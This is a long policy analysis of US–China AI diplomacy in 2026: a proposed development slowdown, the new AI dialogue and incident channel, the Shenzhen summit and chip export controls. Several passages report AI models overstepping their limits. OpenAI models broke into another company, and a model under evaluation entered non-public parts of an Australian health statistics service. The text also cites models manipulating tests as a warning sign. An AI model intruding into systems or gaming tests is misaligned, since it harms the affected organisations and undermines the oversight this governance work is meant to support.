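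The medical delay might also be shorter than the slowdown. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with Cotra, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the outside world already limits how fast AI improves, because developers have to try it in real conditions and wait for it to fail before they can improve it. They use self-driving cars as an example. Drugs similarly have to go through trials. If trials are what hold up a cure, getting a better model six months later would delay the cure by less than six months.

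Economic losses are just as uncertain. Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford index puts AI's productivity gains at 14 to 50%, but those gains come from models that people already have and would keep during a slowdown. They would lose the improvement from the next models, which nobody can measure in advance. According to The Decoder, businesses do not yet have reliable ways to measure their return even on current models.

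American labs would lose some revenue. Chinese models are often cheaper: DeepSeek V4 cost less than a comparable OpenAI model in five of CAISI's seven tests. Customers who no longer expect a much better American model soon would have more reason to switch. ChinaTalk also expects American labs to lose revenue but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese companies.

A slowdown that doesn't limit chips may also lose some of the time it gained. Labs could keep buying chips during the slowdown and use them all when it ended. If each doubling of capacity is worth about three months of progress, as the estimate for the American lead implies, a lab that quadrupled its stock could make up about six months afterwards. No one has observed such a jump. Governments could reduce it by limiting chip production or by ending the slowdown gradually.

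Secret projects would also gain, because their competitors would have stopped or slowed down. There is no public evidence of a large secret project. The New Indian Express compares the difficulty of detecting one with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. A limit on the speed of AI research would likewise be harder to check than a limit on missiles, which satellites can count, and the countries with the best spies would worry least about missing a violation.

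### Would the leading labs benefit?

A slowdown could also protect the companies that are already ahead. Alberto thinks OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier and other labs will find it hard to catch up. Equal limits on the rate of progress would make it even harder, while a ceiling would let competitors catch up. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) adds that rules favour large firms, an objection that also applies to licences. In most industries, an agreement among rivals to improve their products more slowly would look like a cartel, so Amodei's second step needs the government's permission.

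Karpf suspects Amodei's motives for a different reason. Amodei says he is very worried, yet he has not delayed Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. A company that is about to ask investors for money can benefit from describing its product as almost too powerful. But a chief executive who only wanted a high share price would not obviously ask for limits on his company's growth, and employees at competing labs signed a similar statement before he published his plan. Amodei's interests are a good reason to have someone else write the rules, but they are weak evidence of whether the danger is real.

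### The case against slowing down

Opponents most often argue that a slowdown would endanger the United States' lead over China. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that the country was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has described China as "nanoseconds behind", and Parekh reports that Huang rejected a slowdown two days before Amodei's essay appeared.

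Sacks's estimate agrees with most of the measurements, but that doesn't mean every month is equally valuable. If a three-month slowdown leaves the United States four months ahead, what it loses depends on what it could have done with a seven-month lead but not with a four-month one. Huang's figure is not a serious estimate. 80,000 Hours notes that both men have supported selling more American chips abroad, and Huang wants to sell them to China, which would shrink the lead that the argument depends on. Nvidia would earn money from those sales, and it would probably sell fewer chips in a slowdown.

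The Blaze objects that earlier warnings were wrong. In 2019, when Amodei was OpenAI's research director, the company withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model because it feared a flood of fake news and spam. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless by later standards. That is a fair reason to ask for evidence, and there is more of it now than in 2019, when the warning was a prediction about misuse. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company. The incident did little damage, so it is stronger evidence that such systems can escape control than it is for any particular forecast of catastrophe.

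Another alternative to slowing down is to let the courts make labs pay for the harm they cause. Amodei wants to keep that liability but thinks it is insufficient without regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees. Liability works best for harms that a company can afford to pay for. It would do much less to deter labs from taking a small risk of damage on the scale Amodei describes, because a lab that caused hundreds of billions of dollars in losses might go bankrupt before paying in full.

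Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who took part in ChinaTalk's discussion, argues that nobody can measure the frontier, so nobody could tell whether a lab was keeping to an agreed pace. Some supporters share this practical objection. In response, Lifland proposes limiting the computing capacity labs may use for AI research, which inspectors could measure more easily than progress. The limit would also slow safety research unless the rules exempted it, but an exemption would give labs a reason to describe as much of their work as possible as safety research.

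## What have the three powers agreed so far?

The United States, the EU and China have all signed a general declaration about the dangers of advanced AI. In talks that do not include the EU, the United States and China have since made a joint commitment about nuclear weapons and promised to warn each other of serious AI incidents. None of this is legally binding, and the three have not agreed on anything as specific as a limit on their labs' computing capacity.

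### From Bletchley to Lima

The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit hosted by the British government in November 2023. They accepted that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether deliberate or accidental, and promised to study the risks together. The declaration does not limit any lab or provide a way to check on the signatories. At the same summit, the United States, the EU and several other governments backed a plan to test new models before release, but China did not join it. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, China and the EU signed the closing statement, but the United States refused.

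American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their governments' first talks devoted to AI. They published no joint text. In their separate accounts, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions.

Six months later, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no provision for inspections, and the United States had already adopted that policy for its own weapons in 2022. But both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting, so neither can easily deny agreeing to it.

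### The dialogue of September 2026

Under Trump, the officials who handle trade took over the talks. According to GCSP, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. American and Chinese trade teams met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, which cites China's commerce ministry, they agreed that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng would establish an AI dialogue, and the two sides held its first session.

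Xi then made a state visit to Washington, after which the two governments announced the dialogue and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Each government published its own text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages on AI side by side. They are almost identical, and both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits. The next exchange is due "by November" in the White House text and "in November" in the Chinese one.

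The United States and China also use different names for the technology. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. The Chinese text still calls the technology AI.

The US and Chinese governments disagree more seriously about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Two days after the announcement, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone and said the United Nations should have a central role in governing the technology (Yeni Şafak,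 *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). If Kratsios's view prevails, the EU will have to secure its own place in any agreement.

Attaching the dialogue to the trade talks gives it two senior officials, Bessent and He, who already meet regularly and report to their presidents. But the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and if it collapsed, the two might stop meeting about AI as well.

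CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the United States and China also agreed at the summit to speed up work on communication between their armed forces in a crisis. Such communication could help prevent a dangerous misunderstanding.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. He also wanted to discuss how to keep human judgment in command of the technology. China's public summary of the dialogue mentioned neither subject, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), so Beijing had not publicly accepted this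 American agenda.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington tightened its chip controls. According to *Xi meets Trump* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for relations in general.

Trump went further the next day, telling reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). He did not say what the guardrails would be or when they would be negotiated, and Xinhua's account contains nothing as definite as a plan to write joint rules. VOA also quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", which is compatible with joint guardrails if they apply only to the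 United States and China.

The most specific result is one that Bessent described to CNBC on 20 November. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included this. Xi's remark about human control is broad enough to cover military uses, but Xinhua does not mention any understanding about them. For now the only evidence is one senior American official's account of a private conversation, given just after a trip that he had some reason to present as a success.

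Bessent also described the scope of the understanding in different ways. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him speaking first of humans being involved in "any military decisions", then of AI not being autonomous in "major military actions", and later of no major operation being launched without a human. If a general approved an operation and an AI system then chose the targets on its own, that would satisfy a rule about launching operations but break a rule about every decision. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored.

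Even a clear rule might change little in practice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than an enemy. He said this pressure could lead commanders to rely on the machine's recommendations unless somebody first defined which decisions people must make. An officer who has ten seconds to approve each recommendation is involved in the decision but provides little protection.

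It is unclear whether the AI exchange promised for November took place. The governments had announced no date for it by 17 November. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Bessent said before the trip that the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. He was present when the presidents met, but Xinhua's account does not describe that meeting as a session of the dialogue. The commerce ministry described September's session only after it was over, so a November session could have taken place without an announcement.

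Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne expects tariffs and the trade truce to be the main unfinished business. The EU is a member of the G20, so all three powers will be there, but the United States has asked the group not to govern AI. Patrick (2026) reported in July, in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, that Washington had cut much of the summit's agenda. Any progress on AI would therefore probably come from the two presidents' meeting.

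| Date | Who took part | What they agreed | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, Bletchley | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm; study the risks together | Joint declaration, not binding |
| May 2024, Geneva | United States and China | Nothing beyond an exchange of views | Separate accounts |
| November 2024, Lima | United States and China | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same commitment in both written accounts, not binding |
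| September 2026, Washington | United States and China | An AI dialogue and an incident channel | Nearly identical separate texts, not binding |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | United States and China | Closer communication on AI safety; according to Bessent, human involvement in military decisions | Chinese written account; spoken American remarks |

### How an incident channel would work

In June 2026, an OpenAI model that the company was training and evaluating entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed any individual patient's records. Australia is an American ally, but if the same thing happened to a Chinese ministry, its security staff would see an intrusion from the United States and could reasonably suspect the American government.

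An incident channel should prevent that mistake. Neither government has published a procedure, but any such channel would need roughly these steps:

1. The lab discovers what its model has done and establishes that no outside hacker was responsible.
2. The lab tells the American government.
3. American officials decide whether the incident is serious enough to report to China.
4. A designated official tells a Chinese counterpart what happened, which systems the model reached and whether it has stopped.
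5. Chinese officials confirm that they have received the warning, check their systems and ask questions.
6. Both sides agree when the incident is over and what, if anything, each should do to prevent another.

Tracing an incident to the lab responsible can take too long. OpenAI took days to trace the Hugging Face intrusion to its own test, and a Chinese victim could have retaliated in that time. The channel should carry questions as well as warnings, so that in such a case China could ask whether an American lab was responsible.

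The third step needs criteria, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, which would leave each government to decide what counts. The article that GCSP republished suggests a more precise list that includes the theft of a model's weights, an autonomous cyber attack that causes harm, the failure of safeguards against biological weapons, and a significant loss of control. If the criteria were too broad, officials would receive so many warnings that they might miss an important one. The article also proposes reporting within about 72 hours, which seems reasonable for a stolen model but slow for a cyber attack that is still spreading.

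Nobody has said who would staff the channel. Bessent and He are economic officials, but a warning about a hacked network might arrive at night and need an immediate technical answer. The governments also have not agreed on what the side receiving a warning should do. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could still mistake a technical event for an attack.

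The second step has the weakest legal basis in the United States. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Bills that would require this have stalled in Congress. Some states have reporting laws, but a report to a state office in Sacramento does not automatically reach the Treasury, and the White House Accord does not require reporting to a regulator. A new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, is working on reporting arrangements but cannot impose them itself.

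China has more power over its companies, but it splits that power among the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the economic planning commission and other agencies. Lee and Hedlin find that some of these agencies lack technical skill, while many of the most experienced specialists work at research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's best models or internal records. A serious incident at a Chinese lab could therefore be handled by an official who has the authority to act but lacks the technical skill to assess it.

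The EU's reporting duty does not fill these gaps, because the Commission is not part of the US–China channel. A European official could learn of an incident before either Bessent or He and have no agreed way to warn Beijing.

Even with all the steps in place, a government might not want to send the warning. Admitting that a lab has lost control of a model is embarrassing, and a useful technical description could reveal a software flaw for the other side's hackers to exploit. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited technical information that does not expose sensitive details. The channel would probably work best for accidents that the other side would discover anyway, because staying silent would then look worse than admitting the mistake.

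### The next steps on offer

Lee and Hedlin want the United States and China to begin with domestic measures. They want the United States to make testing of frontier models mandatory and to set standards for outside auditors. The main federal testing centre has a budget of only $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers one. They want China to coordinate its agencies and give evaluators enough computing capacity.

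They also describe a possible template from the Chinese lab Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and the safety organisation Concordia. The template sorts models into three zones. A lab can publish a green model in full. It must release a yellow model in stages, or keep the weights and offer the model only through its own service. It must hold back a red model until a review is complete. This would be useful in a country whose labs publish most of their best models, since a lab cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

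Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter *Sinocism*, wants a permanent Strategic AI Dialogue led by Bessent and He. Delegations would meet four times a year in a neutral country, preferably Switzerland, and working groups would continue between meetings. Bishop drafted the plan with OpenAI's Astra model and is sceptical that it is politically feasible.

The best part of his plan is the list of participants. The Chinese delegation would include the armed forces and the security ministries, because a dialogue limited to civilian regulators could not deal with some of the gravest dangers. Labs could advise governments but not negotiate for them. Nuclear command would be the first national security item on the agenda. But the agenda is too long, because it also covers financial stability, fraud and unemployment, which could take up officials' time without making a catastrophe less likely.

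The Strategic Foresight Group, the think tank that proposed the compute threshold GCSP describes, would limit an agreement to four risks: attacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and highly autonomous systems that their operators cannot control. Labs would test models for these risks before release and report serious incidents. Bessent has said he wants to discuss uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other groups with China, and these topics correspond to three of the four risks.

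Mass manipulation is a poor fit for a shared list of risks because a Chinese censor may see it in foreign political criticism, while an American official may see it in the censor's own work. The three powers would be more likely to agree on a list without it. Testing for the remaining risks would still require each side to reveal something about its own weaknesses, since a convincing test for dangerous cyber abilities shows which attacks work.

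Wagman comes closest to proposing a limit. She would have the governments agree in advance on warning signs that a model is approaching a catastrophic ability, and on which development steps a lab must slow or pause when those signs appear. The signs could include AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or an unusual increase in a lab's use of chips. The governments would not negotiate how fast AI may advance.

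Limits that took effect only after a warning sign would be easier to accept than a permanent limit on the speed of AI development, because they would not slow the labs until the sign appeared. It is difficult to decide what number should count as a warning. If the limits applied when AI systems did half of a lab's research, the lab could lower its figure by giving people credit for more of the work. An increase in chip use is easier to measure, but labs buy more chips every year, so negotiators would have to distinguish ordinary growth from a dangerous acceleration. Each government would also need to see the other's figures, and neither has offered to share them.

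### Do small steps lead to limits?

According to the article that GCSP republished, countries start with practical measures to reduce the risks of a new technology, as they did in aviation and nuclear safety, and add to them later. They almost never begin with a comprehensive system of rules.

Arms control offers a close parallel. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and in September 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation. Eight months later they signed the ABM Treaty and a first agreement limiting long-range missiles. Both the accident agreement and the limits came out of weapons negotiations that had begun in 1969, so the limits did not result from the warning arrangements. The United States and China have opened no comparable negotiation on limiting AI.

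The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 shows how a smaller step can take the place of a larger one. The United States and the Soviet Union had discussed a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on how many inspections to allow, so they banned tests everywhere except underground. This ended most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public, and so removed much of the pressure for a full ban. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before. Countries did not finish negotiating a comprehensive ban until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

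An incident channel could have a similar effect if it made accidents less alarming while labs went on building more dangerous models. Either president could cite it as proof that he had dealt with the problem. But in 1963 the two governments gave up a larger treaty they were already negotiating. No such treaty is being negotiated in 2026, so a working channel would probably do more good than harm even if it led to no further agreement.

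Whether anything follows may depend on what the two sides put in the action plan and the joint guardrails. If they promise only more meetings, they would be about where they were in Geneva in 2024. A shared list of warning signs, with figures that each lab had to report, would give them a basis for negotiating a limit.

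## Why have Washington and Beijing not agreed to limits?

Neither government has publicly offered to limit its own labs in exchange for limits on the other's. Both say they want people to stay in control of AI. But officials in each country expect a slowdown to help the other country.

### The American position

Trump mainly argues that AI is a contest with one winner and that the United States is ahead. The day after Amodei called for a slower pace, Trump answered that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*, he would leave AI development largely as it is and have the Department of Justice rein in companies if necessary. In his September address to the UN General Assembly, he rejected calls for international cooperation.

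His other remarks are less clear. VOA quotes him as opposing "globalist regulation" and "anything to control or stifle" the technology, but in Shenzhen in November he called it "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" and said "we have to be careful". He has also spoken of joint guardrails with Xi, so he might accept limits that the two of them controlled, but not the international agencies that most of the draft agreements would create. However, "anything to control or stifle" suggests a broader objection, and so far he has asked American labs only for voluntary commitments.

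David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, told Fox News that the United States could check what the Soviet Union was doing during the Cold War, but that with AI "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). His point about verification is largely true of small hidden clusters and research, but much less so of the largest data centres, which satellites can find and inspectors could visit.

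Sacks also said that China had "already rejected" a slowdown. But Beijing was publicly rejecting Amodei's essay, which combined a slowdown with tighter restrictions on chip sales to China. There is no public record of Washington offering a slowdown on equal terms for both countries.

Some members of Congress share Trump's view. Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, wrote that Beijing would be "perfectly happy to watch Washington scare America into slowing itself down", quoted in The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*. Her argument is a reasonable one against the United States slowing down alone, but it doesn't address an agreement that would slow China too.

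The administration is divided over how hard to press China. The Commerce Department normally writes export controls, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of November's chip rule. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* cites a Politico report that Bessent pushed the rule through. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had accused the Commerce Department of doing too little to keep advanced chips out of China.

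The US government investigated whether Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, had smuggled chips to China. Officials disagreed about how to treat the company.

Bessent leads the AI dialogue with China and also had a large part in the chip policy that China most wants changed. That would put him in a good position to offer changes to chip policy in exchange for Chinese concessions on AI, but he has not publicly proposed this.

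### What could a president promise?

Under the US Constitution, a president can ratify a treaty only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 are present. Neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s, so a treaty needs votes from both parties. The Senate approved the New START nuclear treaty by 71 votes to 26 in 2010. In 1999 it voted 51 to 48 against the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which the United States still has not ratified.

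A president can also make agreements in other ways, some of them without Congress.

| Form | Whose approval it needs | Example | How durable it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the Senate | ABM Treaty, 1972 | Lasted thirty years, until a president withdrew |
| Agreement approved by Congress | A majority in each chamber | First US–Soviet limit on long-range missiles, 1972 | Set to last five years |
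| Executive agreement | The president | US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, 1971 | Still in place when the Soviet Union collapsed |
| Political commitment | The president | Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Trump abandoned it in 2018 |

The US president can approve an incident channel alone, but would find it harder to agree to a limit on training that way. A 1961 law requires a treaty or an act of Congress before a president commits the country to militarily significant limits on its armaments, and nobody has decided whether a frontier model counts as an armament. Either way, Congress would probably have to act, because no federal law requires a lab to get permission for a training run.

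The requirement that two-thirds of the Senate approve a treaty affects what Beijing can expect to gain from negotiating. Trump could sign a political commitment without the Senate, but his successor could drop it in January 2029. By then, China might have opened its data centres to inspectors or given up a generation of models. The requirement does not explain the present deadlock, since no president has sent the Senate an AI treaty.

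Antitrust law is a separate obstacle, and it affects the labs more than the government. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Violations can be crimes, and customers can sue for three times their losses. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that cheap engineering was unsafe. The Court refused to consider whether competition was itself dangerous.

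In 1969, American carmakers settled a Justice Department suit that accused them of agreeing to delay pollution-control equipment. Labs that agreed to delay better models would be doing something similar, although their purpose would be to prevent harm.

The government could remove this antitrust obstacle. Congress could pass an exemption, or the president could use the Defense Production Act, which protects some government-sponsored voluntary agreements for national defence. The Justice Department could also tell the labs it did not intend to sue, though customers still could. If a law or treaty limited the labs, they would be obeying the government and would not need an agreement with each other.

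### The Chinese position

Two days after Amodei published his essay, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and that all parties should work together, the Los Angeles Times reports. An editorial in Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay "a 'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector". The editorial is weaker evidence of Xi's views than the ministry's statement, but both treat the proposal as an attempt to hold China back.

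They have some grounds for this, because Amodei does want to preserve the American lead. The Brussels Times opinion article *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* argues that China also has an advantage in electricity, because it is building power stations much faster and can connect data centres to the grid with less political resistance. In the United States, local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 data centre projects, worth $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. If electricity becomes the main constraint, China would do better to wait than to accept limits now.

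China's shortage of chips weakens this argument, since spare electricity is of little use without them. The American share of newly acquired computing capacity was still rising in the first half of 2026. Washington can therefore point to chips as a reason to think its position will improve, while Beijing can point to electricity and the progress of its models. A government that expects to be stronger in two years has little reason to accept limits based on its position today.

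Chinese labs also have a different commercial strategy, in which they try to spread cheap, downloadable models as widely as possible. On OpenRouter, a service that offers developers many companies' models, the American share of use fell from about 70% to about 30% in a year, according to The Brussels Times. DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs $0.14 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs $5, about 36 times as much. V4 Flash is a budget model and GPT-5.5 is much more capable, and OpenRouter is only a small part of the market. But the figures show that Chinese labs can win users without having the best model.

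This affects which limits China might accept. A ceiling slightly above today's best American models would barely affect China's strategy, but a rule against publishing model weights would undermine it. Washington may also become less willing to restrict open models. In September Bessent said the United States should develop more open models of its own to compete with China's.

Chinese leaders may also be less worried about losing control of AI. The Week reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues they do not see AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Chinese labs have too little computing capacity to automate AI research soon, so a runaway process looks distant to Beijing. Chan thinks Beijing worries more that AI could help start a mass movement against the Communist Party.

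Official Chinese statements suggest some concern about the technology itself. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI brought risks China had never faced, and called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. The head of the Ministry of State Security has since written that China should speed up work on managing AI's security risks. Neither official proposed slowing development, and by "security risks" the minister could mean dissidents or foreign spies as much as uncontrollable machines.

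### The United Nations and China's own organisation

Beijing says it wants international rules, and it prefers to make them at the United Nations. Developing countries have a majority in the General Assembly, and many of them care more about getting access to AI than about slowing it. In 2024 the Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries use it, and each government supported the other's resolution. Neither resolution is binding, and both exclude military uses.

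China has also created the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The Brussels Times reports that it was founded as an intergovernmental body on 29 July 2026. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) describes it as a rival governance body.

The organisation could help China set technical standards and win support among countries that use its models. It would do little to limit frontier development, because nearly all the most advanced labs are in the United States and China, and a body that Washington stays out of cannot bind the American ones. Large forums also let Beijing discuss AI safety without negotiating over its own labs, but that may not be why it prefers them, since it has agreed to a dialogue with Washington alone.

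Several of the Chinese agencies that share oversight of AI would have to prepare any agreement. The commerce ministry reports on the AI dialogue, while the foreign ministry promotes a role for the UN. The armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, not to the civilian cabinet, so an official who agreed to report large training runs might have no authority over a military data centre.

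Xi could overrule all of them, so this division explains slow preparation better than it explains a refusal. It also makes a vague agreement easier to reach than a detailed one. Xi can endorse human control of AI in a sentence, but several agencies would have to agree on who inspects a lab and which records it must keep.

### The new chip rule

The United States began controlling sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and has tightened the rules unevenly since. These controls did not stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips in other countries. Rented chips could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026, according to a think-tank estimate in Outlook India's *Xi Jinping At APEC 2026* (2026).

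The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes its main parts. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing capacity to companies based in China or in about twenty other countries and territories, including Russia and Iran. Data centres that already provide this much capacity to such companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027. Most shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, because the US government thinks smugglers are likely to divert them.

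The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. That puts the limit at about 750 H100s, the figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). VOA gives about 330 chips, which fits Nvidia's newer and faster models.

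This limit is loose compared with the one in the draft halt treaty. At 40% of full speed, 750 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in ninety days, more than twice the strict threshold that Scher and colleagues propose. In about four months, they could match the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. The rule would make it much harder for Chinese labs to rent enough chips to compete at the frontier, but they could still train useful models abroad.

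The rule also covers some chips already in use. If a foreign data centre starts renting them to Chinese companies above the limit, it needs American permission even though the original sale was legal, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Enforcement requires exporters to find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. Several proposed agreements would require similar checks.

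Beijing objected the day after the announcement. Guo called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against understandings between the two countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted but hoped to settle the matter through consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

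China can retaliate by restricting exports, since it supplies much of the world's rare earths and other minerals that electronics makers need. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November.

### Leverage and obstacle

Chip controls could help bring about an agreement because they give the United States something to offer. China needs more chips than it can make or smuggle, and Washington could sell them on condition that Chinese labs accept monitoring. It already allows some sales of Nvidia's H200 under licence. The controls also slow China's labs, so the United States can restrain its own labs more with less risk of falling behind.

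Export controls give Washington leverage only if Beijing believes that cooperation would get them eased. American officials justify the controls mainly by the need to stay ahead and to keep advanced technology from China's armed forces, and they would still have both aims if Chinese labs became safer. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute put Beijing's question to the Associated Press: if the United States restricts China's access to frontier computing while asking for help with frontier safety, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

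The controls may also make Chinese leaders less worried about runaway AI. If Chan is right that it seems distant to them because China lacks computing capacity, each new restriction makes it seem more distant. Washington would then gain bargaining power but weaken the fear that might lead China to negotiate.

Washington's leverage from chips declines as China finds substitutes. Huawei's output is small beside Nvidia's, but the export controls give every Chinese lab a reason to buy from Huawei and to develop methods that need fewer chips. The offer of American chips is therefore probably worth more to Beijing now than it will be in five years. But if Washington relaxes the controls too early, China could keep the chips and leave the agreement. Monitored chips, or chips that need regular approval to keep working, would reduce that risk once the technology is ready.

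Congress could remove the president's freedom to relax export controls as part of a deal. A president can relax a regulation fairly quickly, but relaxing a control written into law may require another act of Congress. GZERO Media expected more export controls in the annual defence bill, which was likely to come up for a vote in December 2026. The House had passed a bill on remote access in January.

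Beijing has so far kept the dispute over chips separate from its talks on AI safety. In its account of the Shenzhen meeting, it called for cooperation on safety and did not mention chips. Xi may have wanted to avoid a confrontation at the summit. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that "Trump is Xi's best option" because other American officials want harsher controls.

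### Copied models, Taiwan and the armed forces

In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of models such as Claude and GPT through distillation. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless, said many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry".

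The ministry is right that distillation is common, since labs also use it on their own models. The dispute is about distilling another company's model in violation of that company's terms, sometimes through accounts that hide who the customer is.

Distillation makes an agreement harder for the United States to accept, because limiting its labs is less appealing if a rival can copy whatever they release. It also makes American labs less willing to admit Chinese inspectors. An agreement could forbid unauthorised distillation, but Beijing would probably ask for something in return, such as access to chips. Enforcement would depend on labs sharing information about suspicious accounts, and a lab might struggle to prove that a particular Chinese competitor was behind them.

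Taiwan is a harder problem because China claims it as its territory and TSMC makes most advanced AI chips there. The United States can restrict what TSMC makes for Chinese customers because US export controls also cover foreign products made with American technology. In Shenzhen, Xi urged Washington to "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan and warned of setbacks otherwise, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump hails Xi summit as China quietly gains the upper hand*.

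Any system that tracks chips from the factory would need Taiwan's cooperation. Beijing would object if Taiwan signed as a state, and Taipei would have good reason to refuse Chinese inspectors in its most valuable factories. The nuclear safeguards arrangement suggests a way around Beijing's objection but not Taipei's. Both might accept neutral inspectors, though the inspectors would have to satisfy Beijing without appearing to act for it.

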